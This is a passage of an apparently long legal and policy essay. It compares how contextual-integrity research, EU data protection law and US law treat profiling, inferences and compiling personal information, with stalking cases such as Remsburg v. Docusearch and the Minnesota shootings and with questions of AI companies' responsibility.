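Contextual integrity implies that people will judge the same information differently when the recipient or the terms change. Researchers often test this with vignettes, short descriptions of a situation that vary one detail at a time. In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) asked 1,731 American adults how acceptable it was for devices such as fitness trackers and security cameras to share information. Together, the participants rated 3,840 combinations of device, information, recipient and condition. They found sharing more acceptable when the device's owner consented, and less acceptable when the information was used for advertising or stored indefinitely. The scenarios used the owner's consent, although a security camera also films guests.

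Martin and Nissenbaum (2017) used vignettes about government records in *Privacy Interests in Public Records*. They varied who received facts such as marital status or property ownership, and whether the facts came from the person, the government or a data broker. Both the recipient and the source affected how appropriate people found the sharing, even though the facts were already on public record. This counts against the usual defence of compiling public information, which is that a requester may do anything with it.

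Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a model could infer from their own chat histories, rather than giving them vignettes about imaginary people. Each participant chose six inferences, and the tool added six that it classed as most sensitive. This gave 215 ratings, with one missing. Participants were more curious than upset, and their average comfort with the inferences was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. All participants then rated their comfort with three uses of each inference.

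| Who would use the inference, and why | All types | Interests | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to choose advertisements | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

The ratings largely fit the theory. People were less comfortable letting advertisers use their interests, the least sensitive topic, than letting the platform use inferences about their relationships. A rule based only on the sensitivity of the information would predict the opposite. Twelve participants also objected to inferences unrelated to their main use of ChatGPT. One of them used it for work and didn't want it to remember anything about family.

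The study can't show whether the recipient or the purpose made the difference, because each recipient was paired with its own purpose. Participants gave advertisers and outside tools the same rating for 137 of the 215 inferences, and about half of them didn't distinguish between the two in their explanations. Many may have drawn a simpler line than Nissenbaum's, between the company they had chosen to deal with and everyone else. The sample was also small, fairly young and very familiar with AI.

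Some of the judgements fit the theory less well. People were more comfortable with inferences that seemed more useful (a correlation of 0.61), and one participant would accept being "a little creeped out" to save time. That sounds more like making a trade-off than applying a norm. Individual ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 on a five-point scale. Part of this variation reflects differences between the inferences, but people may still disagree a lot about what the norm is.

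The users in these studies judged inferences about themselves, made in return for a service they received. With Muse, the user gets the better dinner party but the file describes his friend, so his willingness to accept the arrangement is little evidence of hers. None of these studies measured how people would feel about someone else's assistant keeping a page on them.

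## Where European data protection law draws the line

European law gives a woman rights over a file about her even if she has never dealt with whoever keeps it. Most of these rights come from the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. The GDPR regulates shops in great detail, but it's much less clear whether it covers a stalker at his own computer, so protection against him has to come mostly from other laws.

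### When data count as personal

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A location or an online identifier, such as a phone's advertising ID, can be enough to identify someone without a name. Personal data includes an address that a model inferred for someone as well as one they entered themselves.

The test for "identifiable" is in recital 26, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read the articles. It considers all the means that the data holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, including singling them out. Whether a means is reasonably likely depends on the cost, the time and the technology available. Unlike k-anonymity, the test sets no minimum group size. Anonymous information falls outside the GDPR, so a table of average spending by segment is usually exempt,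 although the GDPR still covers the work of producing it from customer records.

The test depends on cost and technology, so its result can change even if the data stay the same. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified forum users for $1 to $4 each. A collection of posts that was anonymous in practice in 2016 may well be personal data now.

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the test in *Breyer* in 2016, under the law that preceded the GDPR. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to government websites keeping visitors' IP addresses. His address changed each time he connected, and only his internet provider could link it to his name. The Court held that the address was still personal data for the website's operator if the operator had a legal way to obtain the name, for instance through the authorities after a cyberattack. It would not be personal data for the operator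 if identifying him were illegal or took disproportionate effort.

A second case, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) describes how the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors. The SRB collected their comments, replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back, and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled his decision.

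In September 2025 the Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment. It held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions, and that the SRB's duty to name recipients depended on what the SRB itself knew when it collected the comments (Clifford Chance, *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB*, 2025). But it also held that coded data are not personal "in all cases and for every person" (Kennedys, *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*). They are personal for a recipient such as Deloitte only if it could realistically identify anyone. The same file can therefore be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another, which Chiara's *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (2025) calls a relative approach. The case arose under a parallel law for EU institutions, but the two laws define personal data in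 the same way (Baker Botts, *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*).

Suppose a shop replaces its customers' names with codes and uploads the file to an AI company for request A. The file is still personal data for the shop, which has the key and must tell its customers who receives their data. Whether it is also personal data for the AI company depends on what that company could do with it. A company whose model can search the web and compare details has much better means of identifying people than Deloitte, which had a set of comments and no key, so it shouldn't assume that the codes put the file outside the law.

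### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a relative test into Article 4(1) as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, information would not be personal for a company that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. Nor would information become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. This could help a data broker that holds phone identifiers without names and sells them to buyers who can find the names. The change would make little difference to E and F, where the requester starts with a name.

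Business groups supported the revised definition of personal data. When a Council draft dropped it in February 2026, the D9+ business federations (2026) wrote that losing it would undermine the package's aim of simplifying the rules. The EU's data protection authorities had objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, argues that the Commission's plan would leave even online advertising outside the GDPR. That is a campaigner's reading, but the worry is reasonable because much online advertising uses identifiers without names.

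The change now looks unlikely to pass. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes and keeping the key separately (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, also opposes amending the definition (Tar, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*, 2026). Parliament had not yet agreed its own position when the member states announced theirs, and negotiations can't begin until it does. In mid-November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned, so the 2016 definition remains the law.

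A similarly named law that has already passed amends the AI Act but does not change the GDPR's definition of personal data. The Commission split its digital package into two proposals, one on data and cybersecurity and one on AI, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains. Parliament approved the AI proposal in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and it has been in force since July 2026.

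### What a shop may do with its customer file

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process the data. In requests A to D, the controller is the shop. Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their preferences, health, behaviour, location or movements. Profiling therefore includes both scoring accounts for an email offer and predicting where a woman will be on Tuesday.

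Profiling is legal if the controller has one of the six grounds in Article 6. A shop would normally use consent or legitimate interests. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative act. Under Article 7, the shop must be able to prove that it has consent, keep the request clearly separate from other terms, and make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. Clicking to accept terms that included giving up a first-born child, as people did in Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's experiment, would not meet these requirements. A shop that tells an AI system "all our customers consented" should have records of that consent.

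To rely on the other ground, legitimate interests, the shop must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the customer's interests and rights must not outweigh it. Under Recital 47, direct marketing can be such an interest, but the shop must also consider what the customer could reasonably expect, given her relationship with the shop and the setting in which it collected her data. This test is close to contextual integrity, except that the shop does the weighing itself and a regulator may never check the result.

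Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b), the shop must collect data for specified purposes and not use it later in ways incompatible with them. To decide whether a new use is compatible, the shop must consider the factors in Article 6(4), which include the link between the old and new purposes, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the person and any safeguards. Statistical uses count as compatible if the shop applies suitable safeguards, so request A is easy to justify. Whether request D, the list of one segment's customers in one building, is compatible depends on the reason for it. Customers gave their addresses for deliveries, so a list that helps a driver plan a route is probably fine, but the same list for an employee who is curious about his neighbours is not.

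A minimum group size would block both versions of D. Someone applying the GDPR can tell them apart, but only if they know why the requester wants the list.

Under Article 21, the customer can also object to direct marketing at any time, and the shop must then stop both the marketing and any profiling connected with it. She doesn't have to give a reason, and the shop can't argue that its interests outweigh hers. Her right to object to other processing based on legitimate interests is weaker, because she must point to her particular situation and the shop may continue if it shows compelling grounds. A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, also requires consent for marketing emails, except those offering similar products to existing customers.

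Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank that lets software alone refuse a loan has to meet the article's conditions. Missing out on a discount code is rarely significant enough, so Article 22 hardly affects request B.

### Sensitive facts that a shop infers

Request C, inferring which customers are pregnant, falls under much stricter rules. Article 9 prohibits processing data about someone's health, sex life or sexual orientation, and data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership. A shop could normally use only one of the ten exceptions, explicit consent. The article would have little effect on customer analytics if it covered only facts that people had stated, and not those a shop inferred.

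The Court of Justice dealt with this in *OT*, a Lithuanian case decided in August 2022. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online. The head of one such body refused to file his. The declarations named the official's spouse or partner, so readers could often deduce the official's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing the name therefore counted as processing special-category data, even though no declaration stated anyone's orientation.

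In the *Lindenapotheke* case in 2024, the Court applied similar reasoning to shopping. A German pharmacy sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and the Court held that the order details were health data. It was enough that the medicines were probably for the customer, even if she might have been buying for someone else.

Under these rulings, Target's pregnancy list would probably be unlawful in Europe without explicit consent from every woman on it. Target's marketers also worked with probabilities, and they inferred the pregnancies themselves. Some doubt remains because buying unscented lotion is weaker evidence about health than buying a medicine, and the Court has not ruled on a score like Pole's.

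On a broad reading of Article 9, purchase records are sensitive if someone could deduce a customer's religion or illness from them. A supermarket's records of halal meat, gluten-free bread and nicotine patches would all qualify, so it would need explicit consent for request A as well. Limiting the rule to companies that actually draw the inference would clearly separate A from C, but a shop can't safely rely on that limit because the Court did not ask whether the Lithuanian commission or the German pharmacy wanted to deduce anything.

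### Advertising on platforms

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online services, adds two prohibitions for online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. Platforms may not show anyone an advertisement based on profiling that uses Article 9 data, even with the person's consent. They also may not show advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are under 18.

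These bans don't affect a shop that emails its own customers, so the GDPR still governs C if the shop sends the coupons itself. The bans also don't set a minimum audience size. A location and five professional skills were usually enough to single out one LinkedIn user, and none of those facts is in a sensitive category. Platforms must tell viewers the main criteria used to target each advertisement, but a woman who sees an ordinary shoe advertisement has little reason to check whether somebody aimed it at her alone.

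### Compiling facts about a named person

In request E, a salesperson wants a summary of a business contact from public pages. Data from public pages are still personal data, so the salesperson's employer needs a legal basis, and legitimate interests is usually sufficient. Most people expect someone to read their company biography before a business meeting, but not to look up their children, and including the children in the summary would be difficult to justify as necessary.

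Article 14 then requires the employer to tell the contact what kind of data it holds about her, why it holds them, and where they came from. It must do so within a month, or when it first communicates with her if that is sooner. Read literally, this requires many salespeople to disclose their web searches about a contact when they first meet her, but few do. The employer is exempt if telling her would take disproportionate effort, or would make the aim of the processing impossible or seriously harder to achieve. The second exception matters to a process server, whose defendant might disappear if warned.

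Here is how these rules probably apply to the six requests.

| Request | Rules that matter most | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A. Segment 40,000 customers | Legitimate interests, purpose limitation | Lawful, and the finished table may be anonymous |
| B. Score accounts for an offer | Profiling, right to object | Lawful until the customer objects |
| C. Infer pregnancy | Special-category data | Unlawful without explicit consent |
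| D. List customers in one building | Purpose limitation | Depends on the shop's reason |
| E. Summarise a business contact | Legitimate interests, duty to inform | Usually lawful if it keeps to her work |
| F. Find a former colleague's home and when she is alone | Household exemption | Unlawful if the GDPR applies to him |

### The household exemption

The doubt about F comes from Article 2(2)(c), which excludes processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Recital 18 explains that such an activity has no connection to a professional or commercial one, and gives letters, address books, social networking and related online activity as examples. According to *I tweet therefore I am subject to data protection law* (Van Alsenoy, 2016), the Council proposed a much broader exemption during the negotiations, but Parliament wanted a narrow one. They settled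 on the wording of the 1995 law and put the reference to social networking in the recital.

The Court of Justice has interpreted that wording narrowly. Bodil Lindqvist, a church volunteer in Sweden, used her home computer to make web pages describing the jobs and hobbies of 18 people from her parish. She also mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot. In 2003 the Court held that the exemption covers only activities within private or family life, and that it clearly doesn't cover publishing data to an unlimited number of people on the internet. The Court also treated the foot injury as health data.

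František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put a camera under the eaves of his house after repeated attacks on his family and home. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The footage led police to two suspects, one of whom complained about the recording. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice held that the exemption for purely personal or household activity did not apply, because the camera recorded a public space outside his private setting. It added that his interest in protecting his property and family could still make the recording lawful.

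The man in F has a fair argument that he is exempt, because he searches at home, shows the result to nobody and makes no money from it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes the exemption in terms that seem to fit him. According to its *What is the household exemption?*, the exemption covers data that an individual keeps for personal affairs or recreation, as long as he doesn't publish them or use them for business.

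The argument against him is that if filming a strip of footpath is not "purely" personal, as *Ryneš* held, then tracking a woman between her gym, her office and her front door does not seem to be either. She is the sole subject of his file, whereas an address book concerns other people's lives only incidentally. This argument seems stronger to me than his, at least if he keeps monitoring her, but it is weaker for a single search. The Court does not appear to have decided a case about a private dossier that its maker never published.

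Even if he lost that argument, the GDPR would do little to protect her in practice. He would have to tell her about the file within a month, which a stalker is unlikely to do, and she can't complain to a regulator about a file she doesn't know exists. The rules are easier to enforce against the shop, which has a registered address and a lot to lose from a fine. A company that scores a woman for a discount code must have a legal ground, tell her about it and stop when she objects, but a man who works out which evenings she spends alone may have none of these duties.

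Narrowing the exemption would also remove protection from people who deserve it. A survivor who checks whether her abuser has moved to her town is processing his personal data. Without the exemption, she might have to notify him, unless she could show that doing so would defeat her purpose. The exemption depends on the kind of activity, not the harm, so it treats her and the man in F alike.

### Whether the AI company is responsible

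His exemption does not cover the company whose assistant he uses. Under the last sentence of recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for personal or household processing. A processor is a company that handles data on a controller's behalf. The AI company is clearly a controller when it uses conversations for its own purposes, such as training a model. It is less clear whether the company is a controller or a processor when its assistant searches for a woman at a user's request.

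The company could argue that it is only a processor, because the user chose the woman and the purpose. That reasonably describes a business service that segments a shop's file under contract, as in A to D. It fits F less well, because the company decides which sources its assistant searches, what it may infer and which requests it declines. Article 26 makes two parties joint controllers if they determine the purposes and means together.

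The closest precedent is *Google Spain*, from 2014. Mario Costeja González objected that a search for his name led to old newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property to recover debts. Google argued that it merely indexed what others had published. The Court of Justice held that Google was a controller of its own search activity, reasoning that a search for someone's name brings together facts that would otherwise be very hard to connect and lets any user build a profile of that person. An assistant that reads the pages and writes the profile itself goes further than a list of links, so the company behind it is probably a controller too, though the Court has not yet ruled on such a case.

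If so, the company needs its own legal ground for each answer about a third person. Article 6(1)(f) allows the company to rely on a third party's interests, which could include its user's, but it must weigh them against the data subject's. The salesperson's interest in E would usually prevail, but the man's interest in knowing when his former colleague is alone would not. The company would therefore have a legal duty to decline F, even if the man himself were exempt. The colleague could also object to the company's processing, as Costeja González did.

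The same reasoning would apply to an agent like Muse if it kept pages on Europeans. Consent under Article 4(11) must come from the person the data are about, so a user's permission would not count as his friends' consent. The company would need another legal basis and would have to consider how to inform people who had never used its product. None of this applies to a stalker who runs a downloadable model on his own computer, because no company is processing the data for him.

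### Criminal law and the 2024 directive

Stalking offences have no household exemption. Germany's Criminal Code, for example, punishes repeatedly pursuing someone in a way likely to interfere more than slightly with that person's life, normally with a fine or up to three years in prison. The Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women, requires its members to punish repeated threatening conduct that makes someone fear for their safety. Under that definition, a man who secretly watches a woman may not be committing an offence until she finds out and becomes afraid.

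Directive 2024/1385, the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women and domestic violence, comes closer to covering request F. Article 6 requires every member state bound by the directive to make cyberstalking a crime. The offence is repeatedly or continuously placing someone under surveillance with digital technology, without her consent or legal authority, to track or monitor her movements and activities. The surveillance must also be likely to cause her serious harm, but she need not have noticed it. A separate provision covers publishing someone's personal data to incite others to harm her. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to comply, so until then a victim's protection depends on what her country already punishes.

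Setting an agent to check a woman's posts every day and update her timetable would fit the new offence well. A single question about where she lives and when she is alone probably would not, because the offence requires repetition or continuity. The directive also requires states to punish aiding and abetting, but that generally requires intent, which a company lacks when its assistant answers an innocent-looking question. Prosecutors therefore can't usually act on a man's first request. At that point, the only European rule likely to stop the assistant from answering is the balancing test in Article 6 of the GDPR, which applies only if the AI company is a controller.

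## Where United States law draws the line

The United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR, so a company there usually needs no legal ground just to hold information about someone. Federal law restricts what people may do with certain records, such as credit files and driving licences, and punishes conduct such as stalking. The recipient's purpose matters more than how easily the data can identify someone. A state court, in a case about a murder, gave the clearest account of what a seller of personal information owes the person it describes.

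### The sale of Amy Boyer's workplace address

In July 1999 a New Hampshire man, Liam Youens, paid an online investigation service called Docusearch $20 for Amy Lynn Boyer's date of birth. Over the next six weeks he also ordered her Social Security number, home address and job details, spending $204 in total. A subcontractor found out where Boyer worked by phoning her and lying about who was calling and why. Docusearch gave Youens the workplace address on 8 September. Five weeks later he drove there, shot Boyer dead as she left work and then killed himself.

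Boyer's mother, Helen Remsburg, sued for wrongful death, and the federal court hearing the case asked the New Hampshire Supreme Court how state law applied. The resulting opinion, *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc.* (2003), begins with the usual rule that private citizens have no general duty to protect others from a stranger's crimes, because they may assume that people will obey the law. The rule has an exception for someone whose own conduct creates an unreasonable risk of crime. The court found that stalking and identity theft were both foreseeable, because stalkers were known to use investigators to find their victims and a social security number is valuable to an identity thief. It therefore concluded that an investigator or broker who sells personal information must take reasonable care not to endanger the subject, especially when the seller doesn't know the client or the client's purpose.

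The court's account of the orders contains no hint of violence. The risk was foreseeable from the trade as a whole, so Remsburg didn't have to show that Youens had revealed his intentions.

Docusearch owed Boyer reasonable care when it sold personal information about her, even though her work address was not secret. The court held that a workplace the public can readily observe is not private, so obtaining its address could not support a claim for intrusion upon seclusion, the legal term for prying into someone's private affairs. A company may therefore have to be careful about whom it tells a fact that could put someone in danger, even if the fact is too public to support a privacy claim.

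The court did not explain what reasonable care would have involved, and it left the federal court to decide whether Docusearch had been careless. According to Privacy International's *New Hampshire Supreme Court rules information brokers liable for harms*, the ruling led private investigators to regulate themselves more carefully.

### Whether the same duty covers an AI assistant

No court appears to have decided whether an AI company owes this duty to the people its users ask about. The woman suing OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend's harassment raises a related question, but her complaint is about reports ChatGPT helped him write, not an address it found.

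Much of the reasoning in *Remsburg* applies well to AI assistants. An AI company often knows no more about a user's purpose than Docusearch knew about Youens's. Stalking is also at least as foreseeable as it was in 1999, since models in published experiments have compiled accurate dossiers for less than $3. If a court followed *Remsburg*, the politeness of a request would not be a sufficient defense for the company.

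However, the New Hampshire court's ruling concerned businesses that sell facts about people. Finding a particular person is a small part of what people do with a general assistant, and a duty to vet every user would cost a company with a billion users far more. Courts in other states don't have to follow New Hampshire's ruling. The company could also argue that the stalker would have found the address anyway.

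Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is another possible defence. This 1996 federal law generally protects online services from liability for information somebody else provided. An assistant that displays a passage from a web page has a reasonable claim to this protection. It has a weaker claim if it works out from twenty pages that a woman is alone on Tuesdays, because nobody else provided that statement. The case for a duty of care is therefore strongest for an agent that searches, compiles and delivers what the man in F wants, and much weaker for a model that summarises a page its user pasted in.

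### Records that only some people may have

Two federal laws make access to a record depend on why someone wants it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 allows a credit bureau to supply a report only for a permissible purpose, such as deciding whether to give the subject a loan, an insurance policy or a job. A bureau may also supply one under a court order or on the subject's written instructions. It may therefore give a lender a report that it must refuse to a stalker. New customers must identify themselves and certify their purpose, and the bureau must make a reasonable effort to verify both.

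*Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2002), from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, records that Remsburg also sued under this Act. But the Act protects people poorly against stalkers, because purpose also determines which files it covers. A file is a consumer report only if someone uses it, expects to use it or collected it for decisions about credit, insurance, employment or similar matters. People-search sites therefore tell customers not to use their results for hiring or lending, and argue that the Act doesn't apply to them. Spokeo, one of these sites, paid $800,000 in 2012 to settle FTC charges that it had marketed profiles to employers without following the Act. Selling the same profiles to curious neighbours would not have brought them under the Act. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed rules that would have brought many more brokers under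 the Act, but it withdrew them five months later.

Congress passed the second law, the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, in 1994 in response to another killing. In 1989 Robert Bardo, who was obsessed with the actress Rebecca Schaeffer, hired a private investigator, who got her home address from California's motor vehicle records. Bardo went there and shot and killed her. The Act stops state motor vehicle departments from releasing a driver's name, address and similar details except for 14 listed uses, such as serving court papers or investigating an insurance claim. Licensed private investigators can still get records, but only for a use that the Act permits. A driver can sue anyone who knowingly obtains their details for another purpose, and a court can award the driver at least $2,500.

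As written, this Act separates process servers from stalkers almost perfectly, but it covers only one source of addresses. 404 Media's *The people search sites in the suspected Minnesota killer's notebook* contrasts the response to Schaeffer's murder with how little lawmakers have done about people-search sites, which anyone can find through Google.

Both laws rely on more than the requester's word, because the requester is identified, leaves a record and risks a penalty for lying. An assistant that asks "Why do you need this?" and accepts the answer relies on the requester's word alone, which is the least reliable part of the system. A company that wanted to let process servers look up defendants could come closer to the legal safeguards by offering the service only to verified professional accounts and logging each search and its stated purpose.

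### What counts as stalking under federal law

The federal stalking offence, Section 2261A of Title 18 of the US Code, also depends on purpose. According to GovInfo's *§ 2261A. Stalking*, the offender must intend to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to put them under surveillance with one of those aims. Surveillance alone is not enough, so a detective who watches a suspected fraudster for an insurer doesn't commit the offence.

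For stalking over the internet or by post, prosecutors must also prove a course of conduct, which means at least two acts with a continuing purpose. The conduct must either put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or be something that causes, is meant to cause, or would reasonably be expected to cause her substantial emotional distress. A man who secretly compiles a woman's timetable to frighten her might therefore be guilty before she finds out. The maximum sentence is usually five years if he doesn't injure her, and life if she dies.

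The intent requirement protects a survivor who keeps checking whether her abuser has moved to her town, because she does not intend to harass him. Europe's new cyberstalking offence has no such requirement and depends more on whether the surveillance is likely to cause serious harm.

To prove intent, prosecutors need evidence of what else a person did, such as his messages to the victim or his actions after he got the address. They can collect it after the event. An assistant has to decide whether to answer F before most of that evidence exists, so proof of intent usually comes too late to guide its decision. One question from a man who has done nothing else would also rarely amount to a course of conduct.

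### Federal cases against sellers of location data

The FTC can act against an unfair practice without proving that the company meant any harm. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause people substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has acted against Mobilewalla and Kochava, and three other cases show which practices it objects to.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Main remedy |
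|---|---|---|
| X-Mode (2024) | Sold raw phone locations, and built a segment of people who had visited certain doctors' offices in Ohio | No sale of sensitive locations, and steps to stop buyers from tracing a person's identity or home |
| InMarket (2024) | Sorted people into almost 2,000 segments, such as "parents of preschoolers", without proper consent | No sale or licensing of precise locations |
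| Gravy Analytics (2025) | Sold locations drawn from about a billion phones a day, and lists of people linked to medical and religious places | No sale of sensitive locations, apart from limited security and police uses |

The companies also had to delete old location data or, in some cases, anonymize it or get consent to keep it. These orders came from settlements rather than court rulings, so they bind only the companies that signed them.

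InMarket's case shows that a practice can be harmful even if it is called segmentation. InMarket followed people's phones from place to place and kept the histories for five years. A minimum group size would not have prevented either practice. The shop in request A also sorts customers into groups, but it uses purchases they know it has recorded.

The remedy in the X-Mode case goes further than most privacy rules because it requires the seller to try to stop buyers from using the data to find a particular person. An AI company could put a similar condition in its contract with a shop that uploads location data. The condition would let the shop count the phones that pass its window each hour but prohibit it from using the assistant to work out where any one phone is overnight.

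### California's definitions

The California Consumer Privacy Act is closer to European law than any federal statute is. It covers for-profit companies that do business in California if their annual revenue exceeds roughly $27 million or they trade in personal data on a large scale. It doesn't apply to the man in F as a private individual, so it doesn't need a household exemption like the GDPR's to exclude him.

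The Act defines profiling in nearly the same words as the GDPR. It exempts aggregate information about groups and deidentified data, which can still have one row per person. Data counts as deidentified only if it cannot reasonably be used to infer information about a particular consumer or be linked to her. The business must also take precautions against reidentification, promise publicly not to attempt it, and bind anyone who receives the data by contract. If two companies held identical files without names, and only one had taken these steps, only that company could call its file deidentified.

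California also treats sensitive inferences differently from Europe. A customer can tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information, such as data about her health or precise location, but not when the business isn't trying to infer anything about her. A supermarket that sells gluten-free bread and never tries to guess who has coeliac disease is therefore better off than under the broad reading of the GDPR. This is a sensible place to draw the line between A and C, but customers have to do more to protect themselves. Target's pregnancy list would probably be lawful in California if the store disclosed the practice and stopped using the inference for women who objected. In Europe, the store would probably need each woman's explicit consent first.

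The Act's greatest weakness for someone who fears a stalker is that it excludes publicly available information. The exclusion covers lawfully released government records, such as property registers, and facts that a business reasonably believes the consumer made public herself. It can also cover something she told another person, if she didn't restrict it to a particular audience. So every source used to compile a dossier on her may be exempt. The state's attorney general read the exclusion more narrowly in 2022, advising that an inference about a consumer is personal information even if the business drew it from public facts. On that view, the Act applies to a company's conclusion that she is alone on Tuesdays, even though her address in a property register is exempt.

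### Deleting a record from every broker at once

California's Delete Act of 2023 makes it easier for residents to have their data removed from brokers' files. A resident can send one free request to every registered broker through a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, which opened to residents in January 2026. Since 1 August, brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days and delete matching data, including inferences. They must also delete any data they later acquire about the same person. Brokers face fines of $200 a day for each request they fail to carry out.

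That last duty is important because brokers constantly buy new data, which can include information they previously deleted. But the Delete Act uses the same exclusion for public information, so a people-search site may keep an address that it took from a property register. The Act also doesn't cover data that a shop collected from its own customers. Using the platform makes a woman harder to find, so it's worth an assistant's help, but her address may still be listed.

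Other states are moving in the same direction. A New Jersey law that took effect in June 2026 requires data brokers to register and bans some sales of sensitive data. Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law* reports that regulators have postponed registration until spring and, when enforcing the ban, will consider complaints that it is unclear.

### The attack on Minnesota's legislators

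On 14 June 2025, Vance Boelter, disguised as a police officer, went to the homes of four Minnesota legislators. He killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the state House, and her husband Mark, and wounded Senator John Hoffman and his wife Yvette. In court he admitted spending months identifying and stalking his targets (Schmidt and Lauer, 2026, *Man who pleaded guilty to killing top Minnesota Democratic lawmaker*).

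The *Boelter complaint* (2025) charged Boelter under the federal stalking statute with using the internet and a GPS system to plan and carry out the Hortman and Hoffman shootings. Online research can be part of a stalking offence if prosecutors can connect it to later acts. Boelter pleaded guilty in June 2026 to two stalking counts and four firearms counts, two of the latter for murder, according to MnCrime's *Boelter pleads guilty in Hortman killings, Hoffman shootings* (2026). The next month a judge sentenced him to two life terms plus 40 years.

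Notebooks in Boelter's car listed more than 45 officials, with Hortman's address beside her name, and 11 people-search sites, including Spokeo and Whitepages. The list of sites shows that he considered using data brokers, but not that one of them gave him the address. Her address was also on her campaign website, as 404 Media points out, and the Star Tribune found that the legislature's site had published members' home addresses for years. A specialist quoted in The Record's *Minnesota lawmaker's alleged killer had list of data broker websites in car* (2025) therefore overstates the evidence that Boelter used brokers by calling it "overwhelming". The evidence is much stronger in Boyer's case, where the court's account traces her workplace address from the phone call to Youens.

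If Hortman's address came from her own campaign, no rule about brokers or AI assistants would have kept it from him. Compiled personal information could still have made his targets easier to find, since he had dozens of them and the sites also list people's relatives.

### Daniel's Law

New Jersey had already responded to a similar attack. In July 2020 a lawyer with a grudge went to the home of federal judge Esther Salas, killed her son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband. He had used people-search sites to find the address, according to *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (Smalley, 2026).

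Daniel's Law lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and their immediate families demand that a company stop disclosing their home address or unlisted phone number. A company that doesn't comply within ten business days risks damages of at least $1,000 per violation, as the New Jersey Globe explains. The firm Atlas Data Privacy sends these demands for about 19,000 subscribers, who assign it their right to sue and split any damages with it, according to the New Jersey Courts. Atlas has sued dozens of companies, which replied that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

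Those lawsuits have not yet settled whether the law is constitutional. In April 2026 a federal judge upheld it as applied to a political fundraising company, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026). In August the state's highest court held that someone who claims actual damages doesn't have to prove anything about the company's state of mind, according to Clark Hill's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel's Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement* (2026). Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* reports that First Amendment experts thought this decision probably meant the end of the law. The Third Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, was still considering the matter in September.

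The most recent major ruling came on 27 October 2026, when another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, struck down West Virginia's version in a case against Whitepages and other companies. Smalley reports that the court objected to the law's broad restriction of speech by subject matter, and to how easily a company could become liable. An official could sue without first asking the company to remove anything, and without showing that the company knew it was doing wrong.

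New Jersey's law is easier to defend because it requires a request first. A company that receives a judge's demand and ignores it for ten business days can hardly say it didn't know she objected, even if the statute doesn't mention knowledge. The Third Circuit will decide whether that is enough.

Neither law would help the woman in F unless she or a close relative held one of the listed jobs. Most states run address confidentiality programmes, which give stalking victims a substitute address for public records, but the programmes can't withdraw an address already in circulation.

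### Free speech and public facts

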